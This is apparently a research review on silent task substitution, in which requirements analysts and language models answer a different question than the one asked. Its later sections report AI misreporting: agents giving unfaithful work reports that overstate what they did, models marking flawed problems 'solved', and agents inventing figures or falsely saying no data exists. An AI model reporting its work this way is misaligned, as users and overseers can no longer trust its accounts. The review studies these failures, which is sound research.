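Sometimes an analyst's question reveals that the client has not decided what he wants. A physician wanted software that would reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. While giving examples, he complained that general practitioners prescribed antihistamines when they should have prescribed antibiotics, which is a problem of wrong diagnosis rather than too many referrals. When the analyst pointed out the inconsistency, the physician thought for about ten seconds, then said that the number of visits was not the main objective and that he mainly wanted to help general practitioners recognise conditions that could be severe. Similarly, Hand's statistical clients had no definite question until someone helped them form one. If the analyst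 had accepted the physician's first goal without comment, he would have understood the request correctly but missed what the physician needed.

### How often it happens

Ferrari and colleagues based their account on 34 simulated interviews, with Ferrari playing the analyst in all of them. The clients were 7 software engineers and 11 experts in other fields, such as medicine, agronomy and literature, who each brought one or more ideas for a new system. The researchers used Ferrari's notes and the tapes to collect 232 fragments of speech that he had found ambiguous, about seven per interview.

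Cases where the analyst misread the client without noticing made up 1% of the ambiguities with clients who had a computer science background and 7% with the other experts. The most common problem with the other experts was that the analyst could not interpret the words at all (30%).

The researchers warn readers not to generalize from these figures, with good reason. They invented the categories while studying the fragments, and then did the sorting themselves. They also suggest that the gap between 1% and 7% may have little to do with the clients. The interviews with the other experts were longer on average, which left more time for errors to surface, and most took place after the analyst had developed his theory and knew what to listen for.

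In this study, an "undetected" misreading is one that the analyst missed at first but found later in the same interview. The 232 fragments do not include misreadings that never surfaced, so the figures measure the share of noticed ambiguities that the analyst noticed late, and cannot show how many he missed entirely. Kimball faced the same difficulty when he tried to judge how often statisticians solve the wrong problem.

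Recording an interview and listening to it again can reveal ambiguities that the analyst missed. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues tried this in *Interview Review* (2017), with students playing the analysts and clients. Two of the researchers listened to ten recordings and noted every ambiguity they heard and every question that showed the student analyst had noticed one. Of the 82 ambiguities, the researchers alone noticed 38 (46%), the analysts alone 23 (28%), and both 21 (26%).

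The reviewers had far more experience than the students, and many of the students did not question their clients very hard, so the 46% may be unusually high. These differences do not explain the 28% as easily. The reviewers could stop the tape whenever they liked, yet they missed more than a quarter of the ambiguities, and a student had caught each of the missed ones during the conversation. The two reviewers also disagreed about which fragments were ambiguous.

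A larger experiment followed, with 42 students at universities in the United States and Australia. This time the analysts reviewed recordings of their own interviews, and another person reviewed each recording too. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) reports that the participants noticed 32% of the ambiguities during the interviews and 68% only when they listened to the recordings later. The analysts and the other reviewers again tended to find different ambiguities.

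These studies count ambiguities, which don't always lead to misreadings. A reviewer may notice that "areas" has two meanings even though the analyst understood it correctly. The percentages also include only the ambiguities that somebody found. Still, the students who reviewed their own interviews noticed ambiguities they had missed while talking, which suggests that under the pressure of a live conversation, people miss some ambiguities they are able to recognise.

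Evidence from working companies is broader but less direct. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents chose the five problems they had found most critical from a list of 21. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements (48%), followed by communication flaws between the project team and the customer (41%). A third chose requirements that were too abstract and allowed various interpretations. Of the 93 who chose communication flaws with the customer, 45 considered them a major cause of project failure.

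The percentages are shares of respondents, so they do not mean that 48% of projects had hidden requirements. A requirement can also be missing because nobody thought of it, even if the analyst did not misread the client. And respondents could report only the problems they knew about, so a survey is a poor way to count mistakes that people do not notice. The survey does show that many practitioners regard the gap between what clients need and what teams write down as one of their worst problems.

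### Evidence that ambiguity often does little harm

Gause listed unrecognised disambiguation among the five most important sources of requirements failure. Researchers who looked for the resulting damage have had trouble finding it, although the claim sounds reasonable.

de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a large data-processing system that had taken about 21 person-years to develop. The project ended in failure after independent testers found more than 100 blocking faults, and the contractor believed that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them. The requirements were certainly ambiguous. Three professionals from outside the project each wrote down what they thought 102 of the requirements meant, and they disagreed about 66 of them.

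The researchers then traced the causes of 40 serious faults. They picked five that looked likely to come from ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random. An ambiguous requirement had caused only one of the 40. Under that requirement, batch programs had to finish within "a reasonable time frame", which the document did not define. Improving the speed took roughly 550 hours, a small part of a budget overrun of 30,000.

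De Bruijn and Dekkers explain this by saying that everyone knew the document was unclear. The contractor ran workshops with the customer to clarify it and produced an elaborate design. They suspect that a document that looks good might do more harm, because developers would be less inclined to question it. Their case is therefore good evidence that people can cope with ambiguity they notice, but weaker evidence about ambiguity they miss.

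The researchers found no requirement covering five of the 40 faults. In another 27, the contractor accepted that the software was wrong, but the researchers looked more closely at 13 of these and found that 9 had no matching requirement either. The testers had expected something the document never mentioned, and the contractor agreed that the expectation was reasonable. On this project, unstated expectations seem to have caused more trouble than ambiguous sentences, which fits the order of the problems in the company survey.

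Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, noted that the method's random sample can easily miss a rare ambiguity that does serious damage. Ribeiro therefore searched for the types that people are least likely to notice, and called them persistent ambiguities because they can survive any number of inspections and discussions. A misplaced "only" is typical. Berry's example is "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam", which could mean that the filter marks spam but does not delete it, or that it marks spam and no other e-mail.

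Ribeiro inspected three specifications from one company and found an average of one persistent ambiguity per 15.38 pages, ranging from one per 3.33 pages in one project to one per 56 pages in another. Each project's chief requirements engineer then reviewed the ambiguities that seemed likely to have the greatest impact. The teams had not detected these ambiguities, but none of them had caused expensive damage. All the engineers on each project seemed to have read them the same way, without noticing that another reading was possible. Ribeiro concludes that for these projects it would have been cheapest not to look for persistent ambiguities at all.

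In a later article on the research, *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) report that they tried hard but failed to disprove the result of de Bruijn and Dekkers and a similar result from another project. They conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved interpret a specification's ambiguities the same way, whether or not they notice them.

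This result is substantial, particularly because the researchers were looking for the opposite, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from three projects at one company that Ribeiro describes as known for thorough requirements work. The chief engineers had limited time, reviewed only a few ambiguities, and were reporting on their own teams. If all the engineers had shared a reading that differed from the client's, their agreement would have hidden the mistake, at least until the client complained.

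The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Ferrari and colleagues listened to the first conversation about a new idea, while the other researchers examined documents that teams had already discussed, inspected and used to build something. Many misreadings could occur at the start and be corrected during that later work. If so, the correction depends on repeated contact between people, which is missing when someone sends a request once and never discusses it.

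### Innocuous ambiguity and a shared background

Researchers call an ambiguity innocuous if a sentence has several possible meanings but all its readers take it the same way. One example is "The size of vector-based inputs and outputs shall be defined". Grammatically, "vector-based" could describe only the inputs, but inputs and outputs go together so naturally that readers apply it to both.

Most ambiguity may be of this sort. De Bruijn and Dekkers ran their 102 requirements through a program that finds every possible grammatical structure of a sentence. Among the requirements it could analyse, it found an average of 33 structures each, even with the count capped at 50. Only one requirement had a single structure. The three human reviewers nevertheless agreed on the meaning of 36 requirements. Asking a client about every possible meaning would be impractical.

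Whether an ambiguity is innocuous depends on the readers as well as the sentence. Berry compares two sentences with similar structures:

- "All persons have a unique national insurance number."
- "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch."

Readers know that people don't all share one insurance number, so they read the sentence about insurance numbers as giving each person their own. But the lights in a room might share one switch or have one each, and someone who knows only the sentence cannot tell which. A reader who knew nothing about insurance numbers would find that sentence as ambiguous as the one about lights.

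Some definitions of ambiguity take readers' backgrounds into account. The handbook by Berry and colleagues quotes one by Harwell and others, under which a requirement is unambiguous if different users "(with similar backgrounds)" would interpret it the same way. De Bruijn and Dekkers use the same idea to explain why their reviewers sometimes agreed about vague requirements. The vague words were computing terms, and all three reviewers worked in computing. Ribeiro also thinks people's backgrounds probably affect whether they resolve an ambiguity the same way, and expects more trouble in projects that bring together people from different countries, departments or professions.

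The engineers in these studies were all human and shared a background with each other, but a language model may not share its user's background in the same way. It probably does share general knowledge, since its training text contains plenty of information about banks, insurance numbers and the meaning of ordinary computing terms. Ambiguities that general knowledge can resolve should usually be innocuous for a model too.

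But Ribeiro's engineers shared more than general knowledge. They worked on the same project at the same company and had discussed its requirements with each other. Ribeiro, an outsider who did not know the field, was surprised that they had all settled on the same readings. A model answering a stranger is in a position closer to Ribeiro's than to the engineers'. It may have no information about why the person is asking, what they tried last week or what their colleagues mean by a certain word. One of Ferrari's clients, an expert in public administration, used the word "program" to mean his own office. A model asked to summarise the spending of "the program" could easily give an accurate summary of the spending of something else.

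The model of Ferrari and colleagues suggests that this gap could lead to silent errors in part because an analyst who knows little about a project can rule out few wrong readings. Their analyst caught the mistake about the swing because the client's later remark contradicted a requirement he already had. The handbook accepted the wrong reading of the pump requirement because nothing its writers knew about the tank conflicted with it. If a language model has little information about the user's situation, more wrong readings will fit.

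The analyst didn't know the word "connoisseurship", so when the art historian mentioned it, he had to ask what it was. He learned from the answer how this client attributed paintings. A model trained on books about art history could define the term correctly without asking, so it would have no obvious reason to find out whether this historian's procedure differed from the one in the books.

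## Why a model answers a different question

Many experiments measure only whether a reply is correct, so they don't distinguish silent task substitution from ordinary mistakes. As a result, some causes of substitution have more direct evidence than others.

### The pull of a familiar question

People also swap questions without noticing, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). Someone asked to judge one thing judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as the answer to the original question. In one of the paper's examples, students who had just reported how many dates they had been on in the past month seemed to use that number to decide how happy they were with life in general.

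By their account, the swap happens under three conditions:

1. What the person has to judge is hard to assess directly.
2. Something related comes readily to mind.
3. The person's slower, more deliberate thinking does not reject the swap.

The conditions suggest how to test language models, even though the models may not work like human minds. An experimenter needs an unusual question that looks like a familiar one but has a different right answer.

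In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind, giving models and people two sentences and an instruction. The familiar task was inference, or deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, but some instructions set a different task. In one item, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second calls a female rabbit a buck. The instruction is to say whether the two sentences have many similar words. They do, so the right answer is yes, but anyone who judges inference instead will answer no.

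People mostly did the task they were instructed to do. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference instead. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though not consistently. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, all of GPT-4's answers were the correct ones for the inference task.

This is unusually direct evidence of substitution, because the answers show which task the model probably did. It assumes that the models could do the requested tasks, which the researchers kept easy. The models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones make this mistake. It is also unclear why the models did inference instead. T0++ had no inference exercises in its instruction training, and people also did inference when the instruction was an irrelevant remark. Two sentences side by side may simply look like an inference problem.

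### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported that 42 of the 53 models said to walk. When each model answered ten times, only five models were right every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said to drive.

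In the answers that recommended walking, the stated reasons were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. These would be good reasons if the question were how a person should travel 50 metres. Wunderlich calls this "correct reasoning about the wrong problem", which is close to Kimball's definition of the error of the third kind.

A model's choice between walking and driving does not by itself show which question it answered. In the first round, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving, but only because it had compared the environmental effects of the two and calculated that producing the food to fuel a walk would cause more pollution. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was still at home. That looks more like a mistake about where the car was than a substituted question.

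Newer models do better on the original question, but some still get it wrong. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll by the company that ran Wunderlich's test, 22 of 35 models still said to walk, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said to drive. Extended reasoning before the answer seems to help, since the version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning said to drive and the version without it said to walk. By the end of July 2026, Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* had recorded a single run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all said to drive.

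However, a right answer to such a famous question is weak evidence. Claude Fable 5 called the question a classic trick question. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says people can no longer use the example because models have learned it.

Altering the puzzle helps to separate understanding from a learned answer. Someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so a model that still recommends driving may be answering the famous question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In one version, an unstated obstacle rules out the convenient choice. In the other, a small edit removes the obstacle, for example by changing a couch to a lamp. They scored each model by the difference between two rates:

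S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model recommends the less convenient choice when the obstacle is present, and p(R) is how often it does so when the obstacle is removed. A model that always gets both versions right scores 1. A model that always recommends the less convenient choice scores 0, even though it gets every question with an obstacle right.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the obstacle was present, but it still made the same choice 18% of the time when the obstacle was removed, which gave it a score of 0.82. The ten models scored between 0.41 and 0.88. The people who helped validate the questions scored 0.87, but that score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which these people largely agreed. A needlessly inconvenient choice may come from general caution, so it does not prove that the model was answering a different question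 it had seen before.

Models from July 2026 still had difficulty with questions that required an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash case. GPT-5.4 got 47% of these right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also found more direct evidence that distance was driving the answers. They took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d, they calculated how strongly the model favoured walking:

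s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, s would stay below zero at every distance to the car wash. What they found was closer to this:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

The two curves had much the same shape, and the need for the car only shifted the car-wash curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, δ. For six of the seven models, this shift was too small at short distances, and they switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the models took the car into account, but their answers depended mostly on distance. The seventh model's curve had the same shape, but it correctly chose driving at every distance because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

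In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. In 31.1%, it completed the task without mentioning the problem. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused a model to fail.

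They also found that models could often state the relevant common-sense fact when asked about it outside the original task. This suggests that ignorance was not the cause. But the check covered cases in which the model had already recognised the problem and complied with the request anyway, so it is weaker evidence about cases in which the model never mentioned the problem.

### Sentence patterns standing in for meaning

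A model can also answer a familiar question because the one it was asked has a similar grammatical form. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained three sizes of the OLMo 2 model on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. When they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, almost as often as with synonyms. When the researchers kept the facts but used another subject's pattern, accuracy fell from more than 90% to between 40% and 51%.

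The experiment shows that a model can rely on a question's form at the expense of its meaning, but it is only indirect evidence of substitution. A question such as "Where is Paris undefined?" has no sensible task for the model to replace, and the loss of accuracy with borrowed patterns is ordinary error. The effect is also limited, since the trained models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time when the researchers inserted random words, as in the "Quickly sit" example.

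### Committing before the request is complete

A model can also start on a reasonable reading and keep to it after the user has supplied more information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by dividing complete instructions into pieces. One of their examples becomes a conversation in which the user reveals the following, one piece at a time:

1. The user wants to know how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight.
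2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the answer seems to be 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth piece adds that eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Another language model played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. The researchers did not tell the model under test that more information was coming. It could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or no pieces were left. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the original instruction in one message, and the pieces together as a list. They used the list to check whether rewording the instruction had made it harder.

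The study covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Average performance fell from 90% when models received the full instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. That is a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the original score, but the paper also gives the average drop as 39% in its abstract and 35% in a figure, so the size depends on how it is calculated. Performance fell even in conversations with only two turns.

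The models' best performance declined only slightly. Most of the overall decline in performance came from a wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task. The researchers found that models often assumed missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them.

This explanation fits silent task substitution well, but the scores do not distinguish substitution from other errors. A model that still says 3 hours after learning about the melting has correctly answered an earlier version of the question, and one that says 6 hours has probably made an arithmetic mistake, but both count as failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated users were unlike real ones. The researchers think real conversations would go worse because real users do not always supply everything the model needs. However, a real user who sees an early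 wrong answer may object to it.

### Filling gaps by default

Often the model never gets the missing information. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle requirements that the prompt leaves out. They compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the replies also met the other 10.

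In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning more than 98% of the time. The rate was highest for format requirements (70.7%), such as putting a summary at the beginning, and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. This is roughly what one would expect if models follow the same general conventions as their users but have little information about each user's situation.

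When models had to guess a requirement, their success also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as when the prompt stated it. After model updates, success dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. A prompt that works because the model guesses correctly could therefore stop working after an update, even if the developer has not changed it. The study covered older models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3, and found that stronger models guessed more of the requirements.

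A model that misses a requirement is often still doing the task it was given. A travel plan that omits visas, for example, is less useful but still a travel plan. The researchers also chose requirements that at least one of three reviewers considered important, so they did not know what any particular user wanted. Their study shows how models fill gaps, but a gap leads to substitution only when it makes the task itself unclear. For instance, agents given an incomplete rule sometimes invent their own and apply it carefully.

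### Training that rewards an answer

A model could avoid some bad guesses by asking the user a clarifying question, but its training may discourage this. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that people who judge a single reply may consider an attempted answer more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the answer is wrong, because they never see the better answer the question could have led to. This is a plausible explanation of raters' preferences rather than a measured result.

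Combining the judgments of several raters can add to the problem. Suppose 7 of 10 raters read a request one way and 3 read it another. A direct answer to the common reading would win a majority vote, even though it fails the other 3. A clarifying question could lead to a good answer for all 10, but raters can only credit it for that if they see the rest of the conversation.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes having raters answer the model's question according to their own reading, see the final reply, and only then state their preference. If the question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

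Benchmarks may create similar pressure, which Kalai and colleagues use to explain why hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above 0.

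The same reasoning applies to an ambiguous request, where p also depends on the chance that the model has chosen the reading the grader has in mind. A clarifying question still earns 0, so the model should guess even if it can only pick between two readings at random.

Their remedy carries over less easily. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

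p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses the model 9 points, so it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. If it has a 60% chance of having the right reading and a 99% chance of answering that reading correctly, its overall chance of success is about 59%, so it should not answer. But a model that has considered only one reading may be 99% confident and answer anyway, much as the analyst did with the baby swing.

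The argument is also a better explanation for why models guess than for why they don't say so. A model that answers "I don't know" loses the point, but it could state how it read the question and still earn the point if the grader looks only at the final answer. Benchmark questions are also less ambiguous than most requests, since their writers usually want each to have a single correct answer. Models may learn from them that a request always has one obvious reading, but Kalai and colleagues did not test this.

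A small example in their paper comes closer to substitution. A model has to finish two equally common sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A very simple model that uses only the previous two words cannot distinguish the sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time. When it is wrong, it may give the right ending for the other sentence.

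If two users send identical requests but want different things, any single answer will fail one of them, however capable the model is. The paper's definition of an error does not cover this case because it depends only on the prompt and the reply.

### Tools that answer a different query

The substitution can also happen outside the model. An agent looking for information often sends a query to an online service, which may ignore part of it and answer a broader question. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people. The service uses "vp" for vice president and a comma for a range of company sizes, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees.

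| Job level in the query | Company size in the query | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The service reported success all four times. In the third query, it ignored the company size because of the hyphen, so it returned the same number of records as when the query left out the size. If an agent used this figure to say how many vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, it would give the count for companies of every size. This would be a substitution even though the agent had asked the right question.

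To find such failures, the researchers sent each service a query without a filter, one with a valid filter value, and one with a slightly altered value. If the altered query returned the same results as the query without the filter, but the valid query did not, the service had probably dropped the filter. They scored 219 altered queries to services from 27 companies. When the service's machine-readable description specified the allowed values, all 111 invalid queries returned an error. When only the written documentation explained the rule, 44 of 61 failed silently.

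This contrast is due in large part to the researchers' set-up. They sent all the queries through Monid, an intermediary with which they are affiliated, and Monid's own checks produced 110 of the 111 error messages. The researchers argue that this is how the protection works, since an automatic check can enforce only machine-readable rules. The services were also not a random sample.

The team then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks. Where the documentation gave only one example of an allowed value, the models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts. Adding the full list of allowed values to the machine-readable description reduced this to 0 of 89. In 41% of the 94 longer runs that ended with an empty result, agents told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. They tried a different value in only 11 runs and never recovered the missing data. Falsely claiming that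 no such people exist and inventing a number are serious failures, but they are not silent task substitution.

A failure in car searches fits the definition better. One service described its "vehicle condition" filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The service returned plausible listings, but for a broader category than the user had requested. Li, Guo and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. They could not detect it by comparing search results, because the filter worked correctly.

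## Why the user is not told

A model that has misread a request can still tell the user how it read it. In the example of the departed customers, one extra line saying that 20% was not the share the manager had asked for would have made the substitution a declared one. Silence is therefore a second failure, with causes of its own. It can come about in three ways:

- The model never noticed that the request had another reading, so it had nothing to disclose.
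- The model noticed another reading, or a flaw in the request, but left it out of its reply.
- The model's reply contradicts the record of its own work. It might tell the manager that it had gone through every departed customer's file when the log shows that it opened only the complaints.

### When the model sees only one reading

Like the analyst in the baby-swing interview, a model may not detect that the question has another reading. An instruction to state any doubts would not help in that case.

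The final answer rarely shows whether the model noticed an ambiguity or flaw. Stoisser and colleagues found that data science agents flagged an ambiguity in at most 4% of final answers, but an agent that missed the ambiguity could submit the same answer as one that saw it and didn't mention it. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows what it noticed, and some tools can reveal hidden decisions. In Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, the replies showed that the models had noticed the flaw, because they described it and then marked the problem "solved" anyway.

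### Flaws that models find when asked

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, tested whether models can recognise flaws that they don't mention. Their opening example gives GPT-4 some figures for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into positive and negative. Half the cases are positive, the accuracy (the share of all cases sorted correctly) is 95%, the precision (the share of cases labelled positive that really are) is 90%, and the recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier finds) is 85%. The user asks for the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

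F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 0.90 × 0.85)/(0.90 + 0.85) = 0.874

GPT-4 gave this answer without comment, but the figures cannot all be true. If 100 of 200 cases are positive, a recall of 85% means the classifier misses 15 of them. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy cannot exceed 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. With a precision of 90%, its accuracy would be about 88%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the question had a problem, it replied that the figures were inconsistent.

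The formula does not use accuracy, so 0.874 is the correct score for the precision and recall in the question, even if the user mistyped the accuracy. But if the user mistyped the precision or the recall, they need a different score, and GPT-4's first reply gives them no reason to check.

The researchers collected more than 15,000 flawed questions, mostly in science and engineering, from about 100 students. They tested four models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable or ill-posed. Each model received every question in three forms: a plain request for an answer, the same request with an instruction to state any issue that prevented a valid answer, and a direct question about whether such an issue existed. The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw.

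| Model | Plain request | Request with the instruction | Asked whether there is an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

These results show that the models could often find a flaw when asked directly, but not that they had noticed it while answering. If the models had mostly seen the flaws and held back to be helpful, permission to object (the middle column) should have closed most of the gap between the plain request and the direct question. It closed between 14% and 35% of it, depending on the model. The models probably didn't notice many of the flaws until they were asked to look for them.

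Ahn and colleagues also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which the model had identified a problem when asked but had not mentioned it when answering. In about 35% of the pairs, it had gone straight to the arithmetic. One question described a combined pile of card decks with 543 clubs, from which Jake somehow held 561 and then returned 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. Asked about problems, it pointed out that Jake had more clubs than there were. (It also objected that a standard deck has only 13, which is beside the point when the decks are combined.)

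In about 25% of the pairs, GPT-4 answered the part of the question that could be answered. For example, it was asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy in a question that began by equating quenching with tempering, which are different treatments of metal. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and did not correct the opening claim. This is close to silent task substitution, since the model gave a reasonable answer to a smaller question. The researchers attributed about another 12% to a preference for giving a helpful-looking reply over admitting that the question was broken. This is their interpretation, since a motive cannot be confirmed from the replies.

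A training experiment supports the idea that models had the ability but did not use it. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own replies to the plain request and the direct question, each marked at the start as answering or diagnosing. Its score on the plain request rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard but valid science questions, barely changed, at 33.9%. This suggests that the model had not just learned to object to everything, which would also have raised its score on the first test because that test contained only flawed questions.

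The test has other weaknesses. The researchers did not report how often the original models, when asked, found problems in sound questions, so some of the high scores in the last column may reflect a tendency to say yes. For the plain request, they counted a reply as a success only if it recognised the flaw and did not answer a corrected version. A reply that answered a corrected version would have failed even if it told the user what had changed. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

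### Reports that contradict the record

When a model works as an agent, its software usually logs every file it opened and every command it ran. Researchers can compare this log with the agent's final report, so they don't have to guess what the model noticed. A contradiction doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive, because a model can lose track of a long job.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, made this comparison using SWE-chat, a public collection of real programming sessions. They first studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

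In one case, a user asked an agent to add changes to an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." The merge was sound, but the agent had pushed it to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. Neither the merge nor the passing tests showed where the code had gone. The user became suspicious because the pull request still showed conflicts. After another failed attempt, the agent found the mistake and pushed the changes to the right branch.

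Another user wanted a card on the screen to show the reason for an error, which had previously appeared only on hover. The agent instead edited a list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would now appear in the card, as if it had changed the right part of the interface.

To measure how common such reports are, Yang and colleagues took one report from each of a random sample of sessions. Of the 435 that described work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond the evidence, so an agent that promised a fix would work after an inadequate test could count even if the fix worked. Most of these claims would not amount to a substituted task. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and the researchers present the figure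 as describing their sample, not all coding agents.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used the same collection to measure how much of an agent's work its final message covers. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

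Reports leave out so much largely because they are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could cover no more than 7% of them, however honest it was. Few users would want to hear about every file search. The researchers also compared the whole session's actions with only the last message, so anything the agent had reported earlier counted as left out. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The 9.4% figure shows how little a user can learn about the work from the final message, but it doesn't measure how often something important is missing from that message.

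Their comparison of reports with plans is more relevant to substitution. In the 2,327 sessions where the agent stated a plan before acting, the further its actions departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions (a rank correlation of 0.55, out of a maximum of 1). An agent that changes course might therefore report the task it planned to do instead of the one it did.

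This result needs some caution because the researchers' method of scoring resemblance produces part of the trend. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six broad types of action, then measured how much of the report's sequence also appeared, in order, in each of the other two. If the log contains every planned step in order, it must match the report at least as well as the plan does. So when a session followed the plan exactly, its report could not score as closer to the plan than to the log, whatever its content. The scores are also coarse, because each report contains only about four claims.

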